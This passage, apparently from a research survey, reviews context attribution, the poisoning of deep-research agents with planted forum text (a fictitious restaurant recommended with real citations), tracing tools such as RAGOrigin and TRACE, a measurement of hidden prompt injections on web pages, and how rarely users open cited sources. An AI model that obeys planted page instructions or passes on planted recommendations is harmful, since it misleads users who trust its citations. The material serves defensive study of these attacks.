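All these methods have trouble with facts that are in a retrieved passage and that the model also learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a question about pandas, a software library. A retrieved page correctly states that a certain command works in version 1, but the model may have already learned this in training. If so, removing the page barely changes the answer, and the page gets a low score, as an irrelevant page would.

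To control what a model had learned, the researchers trained copies of three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each combining three passages from that collection with three from texts the copies had not trained on. GPT-4o smoothed the six passages into one document. Four attribution methods scored the passages: ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT (a fast approximation of leave-one-out) and TracLLM (which searches long contexts for influential passages).

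Trinh and colleagues first checked whether the top-scoring passages affected the original model's accuracy, instead of the probability of its answer. They measured two proportions:

- *utility*, the share of the context's benefit that the top passages provide on their own
- *removal impact*, the share of the benefit that disappears without them

The overall score is the geometric mean, √(utility × removal impact). For ContextCite's top passage on Qwen3-32B, this was √(0.57 × 0.07) = 0.20. That passage alone provided 57% of the benefit, but removing it reduced the benefit by only 7%, presumably because other passages contained much of the same information. The problem with duplicates therefore seems to arise in ordinary documents too, even when no one is trying to exploit it.

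They then compared each method's ranking of the passages for the original model with its ranking for the trained copy. A measure of overlap, from 0 to 1, gives most weight to the top places. The results for Qwen3-8B show how little the new tests agree with the LDS:

| Method | LDS, TyDi QA | LDS, HotpotQA | LDS, CNN/DailyMail | Top passage affects accuracy | Same ranking after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
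| ContextCite | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AttriBoT | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| TracLLM | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| TokenShapley | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

ContextCite has the best LDS on all three datasets, but TracLLM is much better at finding a passage that affects accuracy. Trinh and colleagues fairly criticise the standard tests for favouring methods that resemble them, since ContextCite fits its surrogate to random deletions and the LDS then tests it on random deletions. But the last two columns, unlike the LDS columns, come from cybersecurity questions, so the change of subject may explain part of the difference.

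Across all three models, the overlap between rankings was only 0.34–0.56. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a fault, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the opposite view, that a good method should not attribute an answer to any part of the context if the model answers from what it learned in training.

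A passage can support an answer without having influenced it, and which of the two matters depends on what the reader needs. Someone who wants evidence for a claim needs the supporting page whatever its score, while someone looking for manipulation needs to know what changed the answer. For the second reader, a low score is correct if the model would have said the same thing without the passage. The shifting rankings may therefore be partly a sign that the methods work, since training on the cybersecurity texts should reduce the effect of passages from them.

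A low score is still ambiguous. In a final test, Trinh and colleagues used each method's scores to guess whether a passage came from the training texts. Random guessing would get 50% right, and the best result was 52%. The methods were not designed for this, and the researchers had to invent rules to turn scores into guesses, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a low score means the model already knew the passage's content. An assistant that hid low-scoring sources would sometimes hide the best evidence for its answer.

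This also limits what attribution can reveal about manipulation. If a manufacturer spent years filling the web with praise for its pill, a model might learn those claims in training. The fake review would then get a low score when the assistant retrieved it, because the claims would already be in the model's parameters and removing the review would not remove them.

### Training models to cite what they used

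Developers could also use ablation in training, so that the model learns to cite influential passages itself. Rewarding correct answers alone had no detectable effect on how faithfully models cited their sources in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward the citation directly. For a statement *r* with cited sentences *E*, they add two quantities:

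- probability drop: log P(*r* | *C*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)
- probability hold: log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C*)

The first is large if the model needs the cited sentences, and the second is high if those sentences are enough on their own. The term for the full context cancels, which leaves

reward = log P(*r* | *E*) − log P(*r* | *C* without *E*)

This formula handles duplicates well. In the example with the fake reviews, citing one copy scores log(0.95 / 0.95) = 0, while citing both scores log(0.95 / 0.20) = 1.56, so the reward favours citing both. But if the model would make the statement with a probability of 0.95 whatever the context contained, every citation scores 0, and so does citing nothing. The reward then does not discourage the model from adding a matching source to a statement it would have made anyway. Trinh and colleagues also criticise SelfCite for treating these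 scores as direct evidence.

Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that another team had trained to cite sentences. On LongBench-Cite, a set of questions about long documents, its citations scored 73.8 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Sampling ten possible citations for each statement and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the score to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations instead gave 77.9, and doing both gave 79.1.

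The highest-reward citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model trained on them without any correction learned to cite more text instead of better text. Its score on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data, so that length no longer predicted which citation was better, and the score rose to 71.5.

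These scores come from GPT-4o's judgements of whether the cited sentences support each statement. Chuang and colleagues rewarded citations for their influence on the answer but reported how well they supported it, so the results do not show how much more faithful the citations became. They do suggest that influence and support often go together. Citations chosen by ContextCite, which selects them only by influence, scored 68.9 on the same benchmark, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o when it was simply instructed to cite.

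Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured influence directly by testing whether a model's answer changed when they removed a piece of information. They first gave each model a question with one added piece of information that pointed to an answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. The model had to end its response with a line naming anything it had relied on. They then asked the question four more times without the added information. If the original response gave the suggested answer but at most one of the four new ones did, they counted the information as influential. If three or four did, they counted it as not influential, and they discarded cases with exactly two. They also counted information as not influential if the model had not followed it in the original response.

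They tested eleven leading models with users' suggestions. Nine acknowledged only 1–31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did best, acknowledging 55% of the influential suggestions and wrongly crediting 23% of the others. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, was therefore (55% + 77%) / 2 = 66%. Random guessing would score 50%.

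Zhou and colleagues then trained each of four open models on its own responses, with only the last line corrected. The corrected line named the information if removing it had changed the answer, and read "none" otherwise. Balanced accuracy rose from 49–80% to 85–90%, higher than that of any of the eleven leading models. Training a model to disclose the influence in its reasoning trace did not improve disclosure in the final answer, where balanced accuracy stayed at 50%. A version that used reinforcement learning also stayed at chance, although it left out parts of the method it was based on.

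The trained models still made mistakes in about one response in six, mostly because they failed to distinguish answers that depended on a source from answers that merely agreed with it. The training data also has to cover more than users' suggestions, because training on those alone made models worse at acknowledging other sources.

This is the most promising evidence so far that a model can learn to tell users what influenced its answers. The questions were short, though, and most contained a single added item, whereas an assistant might cite 30 pages in a report. The training labels also come from removing one item at a time, so if two retrieved pages made the same false claim, the model would learn to say that it had relied on neither.

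### Using influence scores in a working assistant

The amount of computation depends on the method. ContextCite's 32 runs each use about half of the context, so scoring an answer means processing roughly as much text as 16 full copies of the context. One set of runs can cover every sentence in the answer, because each run gives a probability for every token. A company might not want to do this for every question, but it could calculate scores only when a user asks for them, or for a random sample of answers that it checks for manipulation.

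Answers from long agent runs are harder to trace because the model's final answer often draws on its own earlier notes. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline assistant that told a customer their insurance would provide a full refund. A standard attribution method traced this claim to the previous message, which confirmed the cancellation and did not mention insurance. The claim came from the customer's health problem and an insurance record, which the assistant had combined several messages earlier.

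Their solution is to repeat the attribution. The software finds the messages that most influenced the claim, then the sources that influenced those messages, and so on until it reaches something from outside the model. If it reaches a search result, it also traces what led the assistant to run that search. This matters for manipulation because a fake review could prompt an agent to search for the pill by name, and attribution that stopped at the search results would miss the review. Across four open models, standard attribution found 11–38% of the original sources, and repeating it found 82–94%. Language models produced most of the correct answers used for scoring, and people checked a sample.

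Most attribution methods also require information that outsiders don't have. MIRAGE requires the model's weights, and ContextCite and CAMAB require the probability of a given answer, which some companies' interfaces don't provide. Tang and colleagues get around this by having an open model read a transcript from a closed one, as they did with GPT-4.1. This can show where the information in an answer appeared earlier in the conversation, but it is weaker evidence of what the closed model used. The removal test that Zhou and colleagues used requires only the model's written answers, so outsiders can run it on any model that accepts documents from them, but not easily on a consumer app that chooses its own search results.

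Even accurate scores would mean little to most users. A ContextCite weight of 2.17 means that a surrogate model, which may be wrong when passages overlap, estimates that a passage multiplied the odds of the answer by about 8.8. Scores also can't be compared between studies. For ContextCite on CNN/DailyMail, with similar Llama models, Pan and colleagues report a drop of 0.36 from deleting the top source, averaged per token, while Trinh and colleagues report a drop of 52.8, apparently totaled over the whole answer.

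A sentence would be easier to understand than a score. Zhou and colleagues trained models that name the source and add, "I would not have given this answer without it." An assistant could do the same for groups of similar pages, for example by saying that it would not have recommended the pill without the two clinic reviews. The software would have to recognise that the reviews belong together and remove both at once.

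## Tests with planted sources

An influence score can show that a page shaped an answer, but not that someone planted the page for that purpose. In tests with planted sources, researchers add the false text themselves, so they know which answers it steered. They can check what a reader would see and how well an investigator could find the cause.

### How often reports cite an altered page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested whether altered forum pages and similar sites could steer deep research agents. At Cornell Tech, they put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, with GPT-4o mini writing the reports. Whenever a system retrieved a chosen page, the researchers' software added a short text promoting something fictitious, such as a restaurant or a dating app. They changed nothing on the live web. These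 are the results with one altered page per topic:

| Share of reports | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| System retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the fictitious item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report mentioned the item, if the system retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Between 34% and 61% of all reports *cited* the altered page. When the system had retrieved that page, 38–51% of reports *mentioned* the fictitious item (last row of the table). The paper's abstract instead describes this second range as the share of reports that *cited* the planted text.

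A citation of an altered page is only weak evidence that the planted text steered the report. These were real pages with honest content, which the agents might have cited anyway. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, but only half of those reports mentioned the fictitious item. (The paper sometimes describes Co-STORM's citations as entries in its internal notes, so the finished reports may have cited the page slightly less often.)

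A worse case for disclosure is a report that makes the planted recommendation without citing the page. This apparently never happened with Co-STORM, but the published totals don't show whether it happened with the other two systems. For STORM, anywhere from 0% to 57% of the steered reports could have failed to cite the page.

The results may not carry over to commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues could not test those without publishing false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. They did find that sites anyone can contribute to made up 12.1% of citations by Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those by OpenAI's agent. Altered forum pages would therefore probably affect OpenAI's agent much less, unless it reads many pages that it does not cite.

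People already seem to be trying this. After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of forums about medical supplements reported attempts to manipulate AI answers through their pages. The researchers then asked Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of its reports mentioned a compound that does not exist.

### A real link to a fictitious restaurant

One question was about the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. Co-STORM's original report recommended four real restaurants and cited a Reddit forum about food in Austin for one of them. After the researchers altered the forum page, the report also called Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, "highly recommended for those looking for authentic Mexican cuisine in the area" and cited the altered page for this claim.

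If the alteration had been live, a reader who followed the link would have found a real local forum with a post recommending the restaurant. The citation, like one of the fake clinic review, would have counted as both correct and faithful. It would also have made the claim look ordinary, because a local food forum is a sensible place to find a restaurant. The reader could have discovered the problem only by looking for Sol Azteca somewhere else.

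OmniThink's report on the same question cited the wrong sources. It described Sol Azteca as "consistently highlighted by locals", although the planted text was the only basis for this. The passage cited the websites of two competing restaurants, while the altered forum page appeared elsewhere in the source list. A reader who checked the citations would probably have noticed that neither website mentioned Sol Azteca. This mismatch was a better warning than Co-STORM's accurate link, but it drew attention to the wrong pages, and unsupported citations are so common in unmanipulated reports that the reader might have dismissed it as a routine error.

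Automated checks also found little. The planted text read slightly more fluently than ordinary posts, so a filter for unnatural wording would have discarded honest posts first. Zhang and colleagues also found that steered reports were more similar to unaltered reports on the same question than unaltered reports on the same topic were to one another. This comparison overstates how normal the steered reports were, because the unaltered reports compared with one another came from differently worded questions. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between two unaltered reports on the same question.

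### Tracing planted text after a complaint

An investigator has an easier task if a user has already reported that an answer is wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics for companies whose assistants answer from their own document databases. It takes the user's question and the reported answer, and then:

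1. retrieves the five texts that best match the question;
2. asks a language model whether each text pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct;
3. sets aside the texts that do, and retrieves the next best matches;
4. repeats this until five texts have passed.

The researchers also tried a simpler method that closely resembles source disclosure. They asked the answering model which retrieved texts it had used, and treated those texts as the planted ones. This wrongly flagged at most 2.6% of honest texts. It found nearly all the planted texts in one type of attack but missed 17–33% of them in two others. Each question had five planted texts that promoted the same answer, so the model may have named only some of them. An investigator might need only one planted text to get started. A model's own account of its sources can therefore be useful once someone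 knows the answer is wrong.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a later system built by much of the same team. To decide how far to search, RAGOrigin gives the assistant's model the five best-matching texts, then the next five, and so on, and stops when half of these batches fail to reproduce the wrong answer. It then gives each text three scores: how closely it matches the question according to the retriever, how well it helps a language model predict the question, and how probable it makes the wrong answer. It averages each text's scores, uses a clustering algorithm to divide the texts into two groups, and labels the higher-scoring group as planted.

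RAGOrigin did well against nine types of attack, including four that made the assistant refuse to answer. On two of the datasets, RAGForensics missed 54–87% of the texts planted in those four attacks, apparently because the texts also misled the language model it used as a judge. A tracing system that relies on one model's output can be vulnerable to the same manipulation it is meant to trace.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also used ContextCite, which estimates influence by deleting random sets of sentences, as a tracing tool. It missed 24–36% of planted texts and wrongly flagged 24–36% of legitimate ones. They attribute these errors to its reliance on a single measure. It probably also failed because it handles duplicates poorly and the planted texts supported one another.

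Both RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole texts, even when the planted part is one sentence in a long and otherwise honest forum thread. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which looks for the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. The assistant saves everything it gave the model for each answer. When someone flags an answer, RAGCharacter hides part of the saved text and runs the model again to see whether the wrong answer goes away.

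In one example, an assistant says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted one names Sydney as the capital. RAGCharacter first covers the word "Sydney" in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If the model still answers "Sydney", RAGCharacter covers one whole passage at a time and picks the one that matters most to the answer. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside that passage, and keeps halving the best phrase to find the shortest piece of text responsible for the answer.

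*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which screens retrieved documents before the assistant answers, without needing a complaint first. TRACE uses gradients to find the words in each document that most influence the model as it begins an answer, and keeps those that recur across several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each of these words as the target, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

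| System | Starts from | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Reported wrong answer | 97–100% of planted texts | 0.4–2.7% of honest texts |
| RAGOrigin | Reported wrong answer | About 99% or more of planted texts | 3% or less of honest texts |
| RAGCharacter | Flagged answer and saved text | Overlap with planted words (F1) of 0.69–0.98 | 0–23% of highlighted characters |
| TRACE | Retrieved documents, before any answer | 88% of manipulated sets of documents | 13% of honest sets |

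(The figures for RAGForensics come from its original tests. F1 combines the share of planted characters that the system highlighted with the share of highlighted characters that were planted, and 1 is perfect.)

The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. RAGCharacter's test was also favourable, because Cui and Liu scored it only on cases where the wrong answer matched one planted in the retrieved text. It might do much worse with a page that slants an answer without containing its wording.

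TRACE's false alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three honest documents directly supported the correct answer, because honest sources that agree can look much like coordinated planted ones. That figure comes from only 17 sets of documents, each tested with three models. TRACE also looks for words that recur across documents, so it would probably miss a single altered page like the one that recommended Sol Azteca.

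None of these systems detects intent. If an assistant gives a wrong answer because it relied on an honest but outdated page, RAGForensics would probably flag that page too, because it pushes the model towards that answer. RAGOrigin does separate planted text from errors that the model learned in training. It asks the model the same question without any documents and checks whether the model makes the same mistake. This check correctly identified 97% of such errors. But a person still has to decide whether a flagged page was planted or is an honest mistake.

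### Starting from a known error

These detection rates are weak evidence of how well disclosure protects a reader, because three of the four systems were tested on answers already known to be manipulated, and identifying those answers is the hardest part. The RAGForensics test used 50 answers for each attack and dataset, all known to match the planted answer. The RAGOrigin test used 100. A reader of the restaurant report has no such information, and so has no more reason to check Sol Azteca than any other plausible name in the list.

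Many manipulated answers would never produce a complaint. Someone who drives to Sol Azteca will find that it isn't there, and may report it. But someone who takes a useless pill for tiredness may feel better anyway, or blame the tiredness on something else. A recommendation of the "best" antivirus program is mostly a matter of opinion, so even a disappointed customer might not consider it an error.

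Tracing methods already work well in experiments, so refining them matters far less than getting more people to notice and report bad answers. Similarly, perfecting citations gains little while few readers open them.

One report of a wrong answer can still protect many later users. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues removed the texts that RAGOrigin had flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. But a manufacturer could use RAGOrigin against a rival by reporting correct answers as wrong, so that the operator removes the accurate pages behind them. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and recommend that a person check each case.

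Screening every set of documents avoids the need for complaints, but then most alarms are false. TRACE detects 88% of manipulated sets and wrongly flags 13% of clean ones, so if one set in 100 is manipulated, only about 6% of its alarms are correct. If an assistant showed readers a warning for every alarm, they would soon learn to ignore the warnings. TRACE could still help an investigator choose which answers to examine more closely, particularly because its alarms often include words from the planted answer.

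RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search a database that the operator controls. When an assistant searches the web instead, whoever planted a page can edit or delete it after people have acted on the answer, so an investigator who follows the citation later may find nothing wrong. Saving the exact text that the model received, as RAGCharacter requires, would preserve the evidence.

### The displayed page and the text a model reads

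A linked web page may differ from the text the model read. The agents in the Cornell Tech study usually received only a search engine's extract of about 25 words from a Reddit page. A reader who follows the link gets the whole thread, typically about 1,000 words, and has to find the relevant post in it.

Web pages can also contain text that browsers do not display but that software passes to a model. Suppose the fake clinic's page looks like a balanced review but contains hidden instructions for AI systems to recommend the manufacturer's pill. If the assistant obeys and cites the page, the link is accurate, but a reader who opens it will not see the text that caused the recommendation. The reader might notice that the review does not really support the recommendation, but would probably conclude that the assistant had exaggerated, without realizing that anyone had tried to manipulate it.

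Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common planted instructions are on the live web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for almost 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news stories and other harmless uses. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, and many of the others were also hard for a person to see.

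Most of these instructions were not meant to deceive people who use AI assistants. About 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, and about 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. Roughly 1,500, or one in ten, were meant to manipulate something's reputation. In the main crawl, the site's operator had added about 81% of the instructions, and fewer than 2% came from users' comments.

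In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models asked to summarise a web page rarely obeyed instructions planted in it. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was 0.2–1.1% when models received the page with its structure intact, which presumably made it easier to tell the instruction from the content.

These results suggest that hidden instructions are a minor problem at present, but they do not show that planted text in general is rare. The search could find only text that contained one of the listed phrases, so it would miss an ordinary-looking recommendation for a fictitious restaurant. In the Cornell Tech tests, such text worked far more than 8% of the time, although those tests used different models and a different task. Assistants also retrieve the same popular pages for many questions, so a small share of altered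 pages could affect a large share of answers.

An interface could reveal hidden text by showing the passage the model received instead of just a link to the page. A feature that quotes its sources, such as Anthropic's, would do this if the model cited the planted instruction itself. But a model that follows the instruction may well cite the visible review on the same page, and that quotation would look as harmless as the link. Only an interface that gave readers everything the model had read would guarantee them access to the instruction, and they would still have to find it.

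## Records and surveys of how often people open sources

An interface that showed readers everything a model had read would protect only those who looked at the sources. *Source inspection* means hovering over, opening or reading a cited source. Records of computer use suggest that people rarely open cited sources, although nearly all regular users say they check AI answers at least sometimes.

### Google's AI Overviews

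AI Overviews are generated summaries that Google places above many of its ordinary search results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied 900 US adults who let software record the web pages they visited in March 2025. In April the researchers reran the panel's 68,879 different Google searches and saved up to three cited sources from each Overview. They then compared these sources with the page each person had visited right after the original search.

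People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to a page with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in another 8%, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They left the browser after 26% of visits with an Overview and 16% of those without. In about two-thirds of visits with an Overview, they searched again or went to a site not among the links.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a July 2025 analysis, also gives a figure of 1%. It uses the same 68,879 searches by the same 900 people, so it does not confirm the result independently.

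The study explains that its figure could be too high because the researchers credited a click to the Overview when the link also appeared in the ordinary results. The figure could also be too low because they did not match clicks on a fourth or later source and looked only at the next page visited. Some Overviews from April may also have been missing or different when people searched in March. Even if these problems hid two-thirds of the clicks, the true rate would be only 3%.

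Chapekis and colleagues could not tell whether Overviews caused people to click less on ordinary results. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, an article from the Indian business school ISB, describes a field experiment that tested this. For two weeks, a browser extension removed the summaries for some of more than 1,000 US participants. Where Overviews appeared, clicks on ordinary results were 39.8% lower. A misleading Overview may therefore do some extra harm, because its readers are less likely to see a page that contradicts it.

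### ChatGPT sessions

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used desktop browsing records that the company Comscore collected from US households. Between October 2024 and July 2025, a visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. The monthly rate for ChatGPT rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7%, so newer data might show a higher rate.

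The comparison with Google is weak evidence of how careful people are. Someone who searches Google often has to visit a website to get an answer, whereas ChatGPT supplies one directly. The 5.4% is also a share of all sessions, including those in which ChatGPT did not search the web and may have had no sources to show. If one session in five contained links (an invented figure), and all the visits came from those sessions, people would have followed a link in 27% of them.

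The records contain 168,111 visits from ChatGPT to outside sites, but 5.4% of sessions is only about 22,000. Either people who followed links averaged seven or eight per session, or the researchers could not match many of the visits to a session, which would make 5.4% too low.

About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no record of following a link from it in ten months. Light use could explain much of this without a settled habit of not looking, since the average household had only about seven sessions. At a 5.4% chance of following a link in each session, a household with seven sessions would have about a two in three chance of never following one.

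### A research assistant and a small student study

Researchers might be expected to check sources more than most people do. Asta, from the Allen Institute for AI, has one tool that writes reports with citations and another that lists relevant papers. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people used both, in a dataset of 258,935 queries from February to August 2025.

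Users followed a link to a paper from 5.5% of the cited reports that a language model rated high quality and 3.8% of those it rated low quality. The rate for lists of papers was at least 15%, which is unsurprising because people use that tool to find papers.

The 5.5% rate for reports excludes clicks on citations, which open a card with excerpts from the paper, so the low rate does not mean that users ignored the evidence. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% between a user's first query and their fourth, perhaps because people learn to check as they get used to a tool. With the lists, link clicks fell by 24% over the same period. Haddad and colleagues think experienced users found enough information in the list itself.

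Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how often people hovered over references as well as how often they clicked them. Without mentioning the references, they asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and to judge whether the answers were accurate. The rates of hovering and clicking were below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

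Twelve students are too few to rank nine products, and the assistants were the versions available in July 2025. Being asked to judge accuracy should have made the students check more, but they also had less reason to check, because nothing depended on whether they were right about questions such as why leaves change colour. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for assistants whose references were poor.

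### Opening the planted page

These rates count people who open any source, but a reader looking for manipulation has to open the right one. In Ouyang and Narechania's tests, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. Suppose that 12% of readers open one reference, chosen at random, and that one of the 9.5 is the fake clinic review. The chance that a reader opens the review is then

0.12 / 9.5 = 0.013, or about 1.3%

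The earlier calculation of how many readers disclosure protects used an invented figure of 5% for this step. Replacing it with 1.3%, and keeping the other invented figures, lowers the result from six readers in 1,000 to about 1.5. Readers do not choose links at random, though, so a manufacturer could make them less likely to open the fake clinic's link by giving the clinic a dull name.

But if a popular answer that lists the review reaches 5,000 people, about 63 of them will open the review at this rate. Under the earlier assumptions, nine or ten of those will see the problem and change their minds or report it, which may be enough to get the page removed for everyone else.

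### What people say they do

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). 94.7% said they checked AI answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the AI provided.

In separate interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29, some said checking sources took effort and they might skip it when in a hurry. Others had followed links to websites that did not exist. Interviewees liked seeing excerpts from a source because these took less work to check than a whole page.

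The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, surveyed people in 27 markets about their use of chatbots for news. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of all those surveyed say they always or often click through to news sources from chatbots. Only 9% use chatbots for news at all. Dividing 4% by 9% suggests that about 44% of those users always or often click through, although rounding makes this a rough figure.

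The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, an earlier survey covering six countries, is closer to the Google study because it asked about AI answers in search engines. A third of people said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

### Why surveys and records disagree

The figures measure different things:

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
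|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | The next page visited is a cited source | Visits to a Google page with an Overview | About 1% |
| Haddad and colleagues | Following a link to a paper | Cited reports | 3.8–5.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | A visit to any outside site | ChatGPT sessions, with or without sources | 5.4% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | ChatGPT's answers or references (the main text does not specify) | About 12% |
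| Reuters Institute | Saying "always" or "often" | People who use chatbots for news | Roughly 44% |
| Warren and colleagues | Saying they check at least some of the time | People who use AI monthly | About 96% |

The records count answers or sessions, while the surveys count people. If everyone read 100 AI answers a month and opened a source for two of them, the records would show a rate of 2%, but 100% of people could truthfully say in a survey that they sometimes check. A ChatGPT session can contain several answers, so the rate per answer would probably be lower than the 5.4% per session.

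The difference in units can explain most of the gap between the records and Warren and colleagues' survey, but not the gap between the records and people's reports that they click often. If the third who say they "consistently" click through from AI search answers did so only half the time, nobody else ever clicked, and everyone saw the same number of answers, the overall rate would be about 17%, far above the 1% recorded for Google. The two studies covered different populations, but a difference that large probably means many people overestimate how often they click.

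The Reuters Institute warns that its respondents may misremember or give answers that make them look good. Opening a source is also more memorable than reading an answer and moving on. Some respondents may also count clicks on ordinary search results as opening a source. The Google study recorded those clicks separately, and they were eight times as common as clicks on an Overview's sources.

People who check by running a separate search account for another part of the gap. Looking for information online was one of the most common methods in Warren and colleagues' survey, and it leaves no click on a citation. In the Google study, these checks would fall into the large group of visits after which people searched again or went somewhere else, along with visits by people who had moved on to another subject.

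Shi and colleagues' records contain a possible sign of such checking. When households began to use ChatGPT regularly, their use of Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about a month before it declined. Conversations with ChatGPT may have prompted some of the extra searches, but a new project or a job search could also have led households to use both. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to link each conversation to the searches that followed it. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) uses such linked records and argues that researchers should study dialogue, search and browsing as parts of one system.

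### What clicks leave out

A reader can learn a lot from a source without opening it. If the link beside a recommendation for a pill shows the manufacturer's name, the reader knows enough to discount the recommendation. *SearchLog* (2026), which presents a tool for recording searches in laboratory studies, notes that people may read and use information on a results page without clicking anything. Recording when the cursor hovers over a link captures some of this, but a person can read the link's label without moving the cursor. Eye tracking would measure this better, and Ouyang and Narechania suggest it for future studies.

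Glancing at a name would not expose the fake clinic, though, so clicks undercount inspection mainly in the cases that are easiest to catch.

Some interfaces also let readers see evidence without opening the source. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that expand to show excerpts from a source, then evidence from the works it cites. In a laboratory study, participants used every part of this design and wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims, with about as much effort as people who used a chatbot to discuss the papers. Much of this reading would not appear in a log of visits to source pages.

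Clicks can also exaggerate how much people check. A visit counts even if the reader closes the page after a second. ChatGPT sent a larger share of its visitors to online tools than Google did, and people may have gone there to do a task rather than to verify a claim. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 51% of those who clicked through from a chatbot said they wanted more detail, the most common reason. Still, chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source.

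### Checking when it matters

People may check important answers even if they open few sources on average. Someone who reads 200 answers a month and checks only the two that affect a serious decision has a rate of 1%. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said they double-check when a subject is important or high stakes, and 52.2% said they do so before sharing information with others.

The records offer only weak support for this. Shi and colleagues sorted ChatGPT sessions by the other websites the household visited within 15 minutes of the session. Visits to outside sites accompanied 13.6% of sessions surrounded by technical websites for developers and 12.9% of those surrounded by academic research websites, compared with an average of 5.4%. But programmers and academics often need to open documentation or papers for their work, whether or not they doubt the answer.

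Haddad and colleagues found that the odds of a user following a link in Asta's list of papers were about 25% higher for queries about law and 20% higher for clinical medicine, but also 24% higher for sociology and 23% higher for agricultural science. This pattern doesn't clearly show that people open sources more often when the stakes are higher. The queries were also research questions, so records from assistants that lawyers use to prepare cases, or doctors to treat patients, would be a better test.

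Even people who check sources whenever a question is important would miss many manipulated answers, because they can't see that someone has tampered with an answer. Asta's users opened papers less often from the reports that the language model rated as poor. They may have found those papers irrelevant, but they evidently did not check the sources of worse reports more closely.

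## Experiments on how shown sources change trust and error detection

Sources can affect people who never open them, because a row of links may make an answer look well researched wherever the links lead. Some experiments measure this effect on trust by asking people how much they believe an answer. Others measure error detection by showing people answers that the researchers know are wrong and counting how many they reject. Showing sources can increase trust without improving error detection, or the reverse.

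### Links that increase trust

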